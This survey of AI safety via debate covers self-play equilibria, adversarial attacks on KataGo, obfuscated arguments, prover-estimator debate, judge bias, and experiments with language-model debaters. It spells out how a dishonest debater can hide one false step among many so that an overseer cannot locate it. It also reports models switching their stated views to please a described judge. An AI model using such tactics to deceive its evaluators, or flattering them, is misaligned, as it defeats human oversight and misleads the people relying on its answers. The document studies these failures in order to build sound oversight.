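A pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Suppose that amount is one percentage point of average win probability, and Bob hasn't learned the refutations for 1% of questions. Alice could answer all of those questions falsely and win every time. Learning the refutations would raise Bob's average by at most one point, so this is still an approximate equilibrium, even though Alice is always wrong about one kind of question. A developer who cared about that kind of question could have a useless model even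 though its average rewards looked excellent.

Irving raised a related worry in the online discussion. In the original game, if both debaters open with the same true answer, it doesn't matter what they say afterwards. He wondered whether both players might prefer such a tie, and so give the same answer even if it was slightly wrong. The judge would then have no disagreement to learn from.

Training may also reach a good equilibrium and then drift away from it, through the cycle in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. Bob gets better at finding real flaws only when Alice's answers contain them. Once she is nearly always right, few debates reward that skill, and updates aimed at other things can erode it without lowering his reward. In the toy model, with the numbers in its table, *f* can fall from 0.9 to 0.2 before any false answer does better than the truth, and Alice's behaviour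 gives no sign of the decline. Soon afterwards lying starts to do better, and it keeps doing better until Bob relearns what he forgot.

In the 2026 form of debate, Bob keeps practising even when Alice is right, but he practises making spurious critiques. As *sT* rises, the value of *f* at which lying becomes advantageous also rises, so the two changes make each other worse.

One remedy is to have Alice occasionally face a pool of opponents saved from earlier in training. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues say that this method sometimes prevents these cycles but is not guaranteed to. It also matters when training stops, because if developers save the model while lying is winning, the direct answers that users receive will come from that phase of the cycle.

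### Simulations with random steps

In the large-number example, a refutation existed but Bob couldn't find it. Irving and colleagues also found a case where the rules may leave him with no refutation. A debate can check a long simulation by narrowing the dispute to one step, but this works only if each step has a single correct result. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose random outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to a wildly improbable final result.

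For example, suppose a price goes up or down by one each day with equal probability, and Alice has to report a typical result after 100 days. She reports that it rose by 100. Whichever day Bob challenges, she replies that the price went up, as it does half the time. The judge can't fault that step, even though the chance of 100 rises in a row is less than one in 10³⁰.

Here Bob can rebut Alice by pointing to the total number of rises, which should be near 50. Irving and colleagues suggest this kind of reply but doubt that a suitable total exists for every simulation. Bob could instead present a second plausible run that leads to a different conclusion. But he could do the same when Alice's run was typical, so the tactic would also defeat honest answers.

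The theorem still applies if the question fixes all the random outcomes in advance. There is then one correct result, and the debaters can argue about it step by step. But Irving and colleagues think practical models probably couldn't learn to play this version, especially in chaotic systems, where a tiny early difference greatly changes what follows. They left the problem open.

### Blind spots that two copies share

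In self-play, the first debater faces an opponent that tends to overlook the same things. Suppose a model and its opponent each miss 10% of the flaws in the model's solutions. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of flaws escape both. If they miss the same flaws, 10% escape, and the opponent catches nothing the model missed. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between, because their different prompts and reasoning give the second copy some chance of noticing what the first one missed.

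The best evidence that such gaps can survive very long training comes from Go. In an idealised form, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium that nobody can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested how close real self-play had come by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing itself. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

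The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers blocked this trick and repeated the training, a new adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Adversaries trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing budget won more than 97% of games against it when it played at superhuman strength. The ring attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to use it without help, and it worked on other superhuman programs. But the adversaries were bad at Go and lost to amateurs.

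KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without fixing this weakness, probably because both copies misjudged the ring in the same way. Neither set the trap, so neither lost games because of the mistake. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find. It leaves the ones that a copy of the same program doesn't exploit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already applied the first, adding positions from the ring attack to the program's self-play training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training that adversary won 92% of games with only a slight change of strategy. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The last defender beat all the attackers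 it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, then won 81% of their games, with the defender playing at a superhuman setting. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but the ring attack still worked.

Since the type of network wasn't the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck with a flawed way of judging positions. They haven't shown this directly.

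The comparison with debate has limits. Go is the easier case in one respect, because a mistaken judge can't explain KataGo's defeats. But the losing positions came up only because an attacker steered towards them, and a person who asks a debate-trained model an ordinary question isn't attacking it. The danger for debate is a mistake that both copies make on ordinary questions, because it earns Alice full reward every time, even without an attacker.

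The Go experiments suggest a useful test. Two copies of KataGo win about half their games against each other, whatever weaknesses they share, so self-play results can't reveal those weaknesses. Developers of a debate model could freeze Alice and train a new opponent, preferably a different model, only against her. If the new opponent started winning with correct arguments, Alice's earlier success would have come partly from her old opponent's limits. If it failed, that would be weaker evidence of the opposite, since the ninth Go defender also looked strong until it faced a new attacker.

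### Debaters arguing against their own beliefs

The central claim is about lies, but most experiments test false answers, which a debater can sincerely believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to isolate the effect of belief. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

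OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another on all 145 questions. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the simultaneous debates, every model argued both sides of each question. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The researchers summarised the results with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In these debates o3 had by far the highest rating, +110.7, and Gemini had the lowest, −88.3. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

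Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinions may explain some of the effect. In the simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' views on most dilemmas, models would do better when arguing for their beliefs even if sincerity made no difference. The questions also have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge moved towards the truth.

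In a separate comparison, the researchers showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for the side the model believed and one for the other. GPT-5 tended to rate the insincere argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Arguing against their beliefs apparently didn't make the models' writing worse, though they won less often when they did it.

When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. The effect was strong in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. By Kovařík and Carey's test, this is a bad sign, although they derived the test for perfect players and a perfectly rational judge. Having both sides write at the same time avoids the problem. The 2026 form can't do this, because Bob has to read Alice's solution before he can criticise it.

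The finding most relevant to free choice of answer came before the debates began, when the researchers let models choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, the models frequently abandoned their own view for the one the judge would like. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched. The prompt had told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, so they were following instructions, but a reward for winning creates the same incentive without one.

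## Obfuscated arguments: errors that neither debater can locate

A debater can falsely claim that a huge number has no factor below some limit and still win, because the opponent can't find the factor that would refute the claim. Long arguments create a more general version of this problem. A debater can split a false claim into many smaller claims, nearly all of them true, so that both sides know there is an error somewhere but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano encountered this in debates between people and called it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

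### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano tested the 2018 game on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges who could follow an argument but would find the problems hard, so they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

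Dishonest debaters used several familiar tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block each one. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims and then narrowed the debate to one disputed claim at a time. Others used a vague word early on and later gave it whatever meaning suited them. The researchers responded by introducing cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the time of the original statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to what happened later. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate could answer instead.

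Another rule dealt with overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater says that a claim is 98% likely and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers replaced this win-or-lose judging with a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a standard logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it loses on average.

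None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. The researchers published examples for three problems, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each, the dishonest debater gives a wrong answer to the main question and supports it with answers to subquestions, which rest on answers to further subquestions. Somewhere in this tree, an answer is wrong or doesn't follow from the ones below it. Near the top of the tree, the honest debater can't tell which branch contains the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it except to check every point in the tree.

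As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument on every physics question they had studied. They based this on worked examples rather than a measured win rate, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### How to build an argument with one hidden error

To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends that subclaim with another one chosen the same way, and repeats this until they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

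Barnes and Christiano show the idea most clearly with formal logic. Suppose *F* is false and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater picks a statement *P* that neither side can settle, with a 50% chance of being true, and argues:

1. *P* is true.
2. If *P* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*, so at least one must be false. The first is false if *P* is false, and the second is false if *P* is true. The honest debater doesn't know whether *P* is true, so they have to guess which one to challenge.

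Whichever the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater has a further argument ready, using two more unsettled statements, *Q* and *R*. The first claim splits into 1a, "if *Q*, then *P*", and 1b, "if 1a is true, then *P*". The second splits into 2a, "if *R*, then claim 2", and 2b, "if 2a is true, then claim 2". Exactly one of these four statements is false:

| *P* | Other statement | The false step |
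|---|---|---|
| False | *Q* is true | 1a |
| False | *Q* is false | 1b |
| True | *R* is true | 2a |
| True | *R* is false | 2b |

Each case has a one in four chance of being the false one. Another level gives eight statements with one false, and after seven levels there are 128. The judge would accept the refutation if anyone produced it, but finding it requires working out which statements are true, and the dishonest debater chose them because nobody could do that.

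It is less clear how well obfuscation works outside logic and physics. Barnes later wrote that her recipe might fail for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. A debater can easily spread an error thinly over many steps when the question is about a number's factors, but on most subjects the debater must also avoid contradicting things the opponent knows.

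### Why the judge can't reject all such arguments

If one step of a 100-step argument is false, an opponent who knows only that the conclusion is wrong has a 1% chance of picking the false step. If each debate checks one random step, it takes about 230 debates to have a 90% chance of finding the error.

The judge could try to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be right. If the judge is 99% confident in each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 90% confident in the conclusion, the judge needs to be about 99.9% confident in each step, a level that human judges rarely reach for claims in physics.

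Even the 37% depends on the assumption that the steps are independent. The same confidence in each step is compatible with very different conclusions:

| How the possible errors are related | Chance that all 100 steps are true |
|---|---|
| If one step is wrong, all are | 99% |
| The steps are independent | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong, and nobody knows which | 0% |

A judge who examines one step at a time can't tell these situations apart.

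Length doesn't distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of the argument tree for each of two honest arguments about their physics problems, and each tree already had around 30 points. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

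They also considered whether an obfuscated argument might stand out because it doesn't match the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. But an honest expert may have reached the answer through instincts built up over hundreds of problems. A layperson can't check those instincts, so the expert has to give the judge a different, longer argument.

One illustration of the judge's position uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The honest debater shows that a standard test finds the number composite and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater replies that one of these claims must be wrong but can't say which. The dishonest debater then claims that the proof of the test also contains an error they can't locate.

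Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find an error in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one. The difficult cases are those where the honest debater can't show this. They may be unsure whether an error would have been noticed, or they may know only from experience that it would have been.

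### What the judge's policy teaches

If the judge accepts a long argument unless the opponent identifies a flaw, a false answer defended by the 100-step argument wins 99% of the time, and a true answer with an equally long argument wins every time. Training still rewards true answers more, but only by one percentage point, and this advantage would reverse if spurious critiques hurt true answers slightly more than false ones. The first debater would learn how to construct long arguments but very little about which answers are true.

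If the judge rejects every argument that could contain a hidden error, false answers that depend on such arguments lose, but so do true answers that need a long defence. The first debater then learns to favour answers it can defend briefly. When the true answer has no brief defence, the debater could favour a false answer with a simple, plausible case.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough that a random search would find a single error, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many errors. For instance, if at least 20 of 100 steps must be wrong before the conclusion fails, ten random checks of a failed argument will find an error about 90% of the time. They thought many important decisions had no justification of either kind.

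### Writing out the whole argument

In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate. The honest debater could then read the opponent's argument and point to the bad step. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras turned a similar idea into protocols with proofs. "Doubly-efficient" means the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work. Alice writes out all her reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads every step and points to one he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

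If the full reasoning has *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than the reasoning itself. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. These limits hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because Bob can predict how a person would judge each written step, so he has no hidden calculation to repeat.

One version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. She excludes a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would judge it flawed. Bob objects, so several people assess the study. If close to 75% of them judge it flawed, Alice wins.

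Small errors in many probabilities can add up, so this version also assumes that if the probability of each judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*². The method works well when *K* is small but doesn't reduce the human work if a long argument depends delicately on every step.

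*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies single-prover protocols for reasoning that relies on human judgements. These protocols have no opposing debater who has to locate an error.

### When the readable version is too long

A model may have learned shortcuts that no person can check. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. Doubly-efficient debate would then require writing out a million steps. If each step needed a longer explanation, the full written argument could be as long as the model's entire training data.

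It would take 2,000 steps instead of a million to write only the model's 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and expand that one into 1,000 readable steps. But this makes obfuscation possible again, because Alice can include steps that look like things the model knows but that neither copy can answer. If one of them is false, Bob doesn't know which to expand, and checking them all takes a million steps again.

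One possible remedy is to let Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of that type. If she has claimed that various ranges contain no factor of a large number, Bob can multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. Because he knows the factors, he can expose a wrong answer. However, his test question has to look like the real ones, or the copy can admit ignorance on the test and claim knowledge elsewhere. Bob can't create such a test for some problems, such as certain cryptographic puzzles, where finding even one puzzle together with its solution is as hard as the problem he is trying to avoid.

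### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a form of debate in which Bob, the estimator, does not have to locate the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong.

The debate begins with Alice answering yes or no to the main question and Bob giving a probability that the answer is yes. The computer makes a random draw using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the result matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

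1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The computer draws one combination and works out whether it would make the current claim true. Alice gains if, on average, Bob's new probabilities disagree with his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
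5. She chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement and whether she predicted the direction of the difference. After the opening, Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow from round to round, so a player who lies early gains less from the lie than they lose by being caught later.

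Consider the false claim with 100 steps, one of them wrong, and suppose there is just one round of splitting. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every step a 99% chance of being true and the main claim no chance, which fits his opening estimate that the claim is false. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01, and if it is false, she loses 0.99. Since she can't locate the error either, her average gain is

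0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying that the estimate is too high gives the same average. Bob had a 1% chance of exposing the false step under the old rules, but under these he only has to be honest about his uncertainty.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice earns at least a certain amount whatever Bob does, provided that she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument meets a stability condition. Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Wrong answers therefore reduce her reward, even when nobody can find the flaw.

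From this, the researchers derive a result about Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. For training, the researchers suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

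The proof builds Bob by starting with equal probabilities for every possibility. Whenever a test based on Alice's behaviour can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the procedure adjusts them to remove the difference. It needs only a limited number of corrections, so the finished Bob isn't much more complex than Alice. But the procedure can't be run in practice, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that ordinary training will find him.

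"Not much more complex" also depends on each round having few subclaims. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so an argument with 100 steps would need several rounds of small splits.

### The stability condition

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't overturn its conclusion. More precisely, suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being flipped between true and false. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

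The researchers give the example of asking whether most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose eight of twelve do. Two of those eight would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. Anyone who claims that this has certainly happened must think the eight studies have, on average, at least a one in four chance of being wrong. The conclusion can therefore be four times as doubtful as the individual studies, so ρ is 4.

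A proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof of this kind, and the protocol uses ρ = 4 and one round of splitting. If Bob is honest, she earns the opening reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. If Bob instead says that the theorem is false and that exactly one unknown step is wrong, she loses that reward. She can then choose any step and show that its probability should have been 100% instead of 99%, but this earns her only 0.01. Bob therefore gains by lying, using the same estimates that defeated the obfuscated argument.

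The same lie fails with the drug studies because Bob has to cast at least 25% doubt on some favourable study, and Alice can then choose that study and earn 0.25.

If the designers set ρ to 100 for the proof, the opening reward would fall to 1/10,000 and Bob would no longer benefit from lying. But the reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ with every extra round, so training would need a huge number of debates to detect it. If a 128-step proof is split in half seven times, ρ is only 2 at each split, but the guaranteed reward is still 1/256. Checking one step at random gives a signal of about the same size. Prover-estimator debate saves effort only when the conclusion is much less fragile than a chain of essential steps.

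The protocol is therefore more selective about which arguments it rejects for possibly hiding an error. It can accept a very long argument if the evidence overlaps, and it gives Alice a reason to look for such arguments. For example, a programmer could provide many tests that together make a bug unlikely, even if no single test is decisive. If every argument Alice can find is fragile, the theorem no longer guarantees that a true answer earns her more reward than a false one. The researchers describe this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

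The definition of stability has changed since 2025. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed an error in the original main theorem. The July 2026 version limits the probability of error in each subclaim considered by itself, whereas the original used probabilities conditional on other subclaims.

### Objections to the protocol

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where several researchers questioned how much it solved. Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title somewhat misleading and didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

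Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the 2025 safety case for debate, asked Barnes why. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that such arguments threatened only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. A judge can already achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do so without also losing honest arguments that look the same. The 100-step proof supports her view, since Bob's estimates defeat the true theorem as well as the false one. The protocol does improve on blanket rejection, though, because it lets long, well-supported arguments through.

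Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument. Barnes answered that the 2025 definition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors could accumulate, including any proof that needs every step to be right. The revised definition is less strict because it lets doubt grow by a factor of ρ, but the smaller reward offsets much of that. Irving added that Alice must also be able to answer her subclaims. Otherwise she could rewrite a problem mathematically so that it appeared to have plenty of independent evidence, none of which she could check.

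How often people can find stable arguments is still unknown. Brown-Cohen and Irving say stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is really independent. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

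A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving said the theory assumes they have similar abilities, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against. This makes the result less useful to developers who want the opponent to be a different model so that the debaters don't share blind spots.

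Charlie Steiner pointed out that Alice could steer the debate towards subclaims on which people are predictably biased. Bob would then lose either by disagreeing with the human judge or by giving inconsistent probabilities. Irving agreed that systematic human error could break the method, and said that other protocols might reduce some kinds of this error.

### A test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, but the models learned almost nothing. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover defended a proposed answer by splitting it into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which to pursue. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

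Most of the experiments used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, trained for up to 100 iterations. The estimator was updated every iteration, using the judge's labels to penalise inaccurate probabilities. The prover was updated every fifth iteration, so it received at most about 20 updates.

The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its probabilities remained erratic. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's measured distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed the prover. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve steadily. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

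A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model shows part of the problem. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim properly, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, even though it had the passage. Such estimates are a good response to a carefully obfuscated argument, but this model couldn't tell whether simple statements about a text were true.

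Guan and Hou's results don't establish their claim that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. They attribute it to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but they acknowledge that their models were small, that their debates were shallow and that they never tested obfuscated arguments directly. Their prover barely changed in training, so its behaviour doesn't show what a trained prover would do at equilibrium. Their estimator also learned from the judge's labels on individual subclaims, whereas the original protocol uses a human judgement only in the last round.

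The experiment shows that the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Neither Alice nor Bob can learn much from the other until Alice produces subclaims that support her answer and Bob gives sensible probabilities. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator (Bob) separately first, then freezing it while the prover (Alice) learns. They also propose restricting subclaims to simple types, such as quotations from the passage. They would test the protocol on hidden flaws only once that training was stable.

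## When the judge is wrong or the question cannot be settled

An obfuscated argument wins because nobody can find its error. A false answer can also win when the opponent finds and explains the error but the judge isn't convinced. A true answer can lose to a critique that identifies no error.

In the toy model, *u* is the chance that the judge accepts a real flaw that the opponent has pointed out. It appears only multiplied by *f*, the chance that the opponent finds the flaw, so a judge who accepts one valid refutation in ten does as much harm as an opponent who finds one flaw in ten. With the numbers in the earlier table, the false answer does better than the true one whenever *fu* is below about 0.16. Self-play raises *f* because the opponent gets more reward for finding more flaws. It can raise *u* only through clearer explanations, since the judge doesn't train. Self-play also raises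 *sT*, because the opponent gets the same reward for a critique that defeats a true answer as for one that defeats a false answer.

### The digit game

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits nearly isolates the judge's mistakes, because the players couldn't lie about the evidence and made few mistakes of their own. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to recognise digits from bright pixels chosen at random. In the debate, the honest player and the liar revealed three pixels each, choosing each one after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game. The judge then compared only the true digit and the one the liar had claimed.

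Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four, even though the liar could try every false digit.

Some lie succeeded on the remaining 11.1% of images. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the digits, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only bright pixels. Most of the bright strokes of a 5 overlap those of an 8, so the liar could reveal real pixels of the 5 that also supported an 8. The honest player could not reveal the dark pixels that would have refuted the claim.

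This weakness produces both kinds of error. If Alice falsely claims the image is an 8, Bob loses even though he reveals true pixels. If she correctly says 5, Bob can argue for 8 and win, also by revealing true pixels. On these images 8 is the defensible answer. A more skilful opponent wouldn't change that, because both sides already played close to their best, but a rule that let players reveal dark pixels probably would.

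The order of play also affected the verdict. In the harder version, where the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest player won 68.4% of four-pixel games when the liar moved first but only 51.0% when the honest player moved first.

Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed rather than training it alongside the debaters to resist such tricks. They did so because joint training needs the right answers during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

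### Judges who already believe the wrong answer

Human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and short debates can make this belief bias worse. For example, Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that he and Alice both accept but the judge doesn't. Bob then has to use his remaining turns to establish the premise, and Alice has no reason to help him.

As remedies, Irving and colleagues suggest training the judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, or changing the instructions. They cite a finding that people score higher on science tests when the instructions ask about knowledge instead of belief. It might also be enough to know which kinds of question people judge badly. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to reduce or amplify the judge's bias, which favours the truth only if reducing it is easier.

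They also suggest a majority vote of several judges, which can help if the judges make unrelated mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because a misconception is common, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

Early experiments with human judges mostly avoided the problem, so they provide little evidence about judges who start out convinced of something false. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges began each debate with no strong opinion, and the researchers list existing views and confirmation bias as things they didn't test. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most of the wrong verdicts in debate occurred because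 the debater with the right answer argued poorly, choosing weak quotations or repeating old ones.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed factual claims about it after a debate or a consultancy. Both groups gave more accurate verdicts after debate than after consultancy, and judges less often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. The benefits were largest for people with mainstream views. Debate also reduced overconfidence among the sceptics. The probability that a true claim wins therefore depends on who the developers recruit as judges.

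Bias matters more than carelessness because judges who share a misconception reward the same false answer every time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce such systematic errors. They also reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight protocol had seemed to help. Recchia also co-authored *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

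### Concepts the judge lacks

An open-minded judge may still not understand the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one small inference. Suppose both accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that nothing has more than one left adjoint. If Alice then denies that there is only one free functor, a judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong. She also can't dispute an earlier step, because she claimed to have found the first mistake.

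Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. A step could look logical but hide a flaw that depends on what the words mean. In a long debate, a judge might also be able to follow any three consecutive statements out of a hundred without following the whole. In theory such a judge is good enough, but people may find this way of judging unnatural and make more mistakes.

Cases where the concept can't be handled mechanically are harder. An expert's conclusion may combine many weak pieces of evidence, but the debate examines only one of them closely. Alice can state how she weighed everything and let Bob challenge any part, which works when the evidence simply adds up. If combining the evidence correctly requires statistical reasoning that the judge doesn't know, Alice first has to convince the judge that the method is sound, and she may fail. Her true answer is then less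 likely to win than a cruder one that the judge can follow.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Several studies have measured how judges respond to critiques from models not trained to debate. Elasky and colleagues had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's solution was right. In some conditions the judge also read a critique from another copy of the stronger model, which could agree or disagree with the solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program can check.

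They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. This penalises a judge who accepts every solution. If 60% of the solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics problems. The judge's scores in three conditions are as follows.

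| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
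| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

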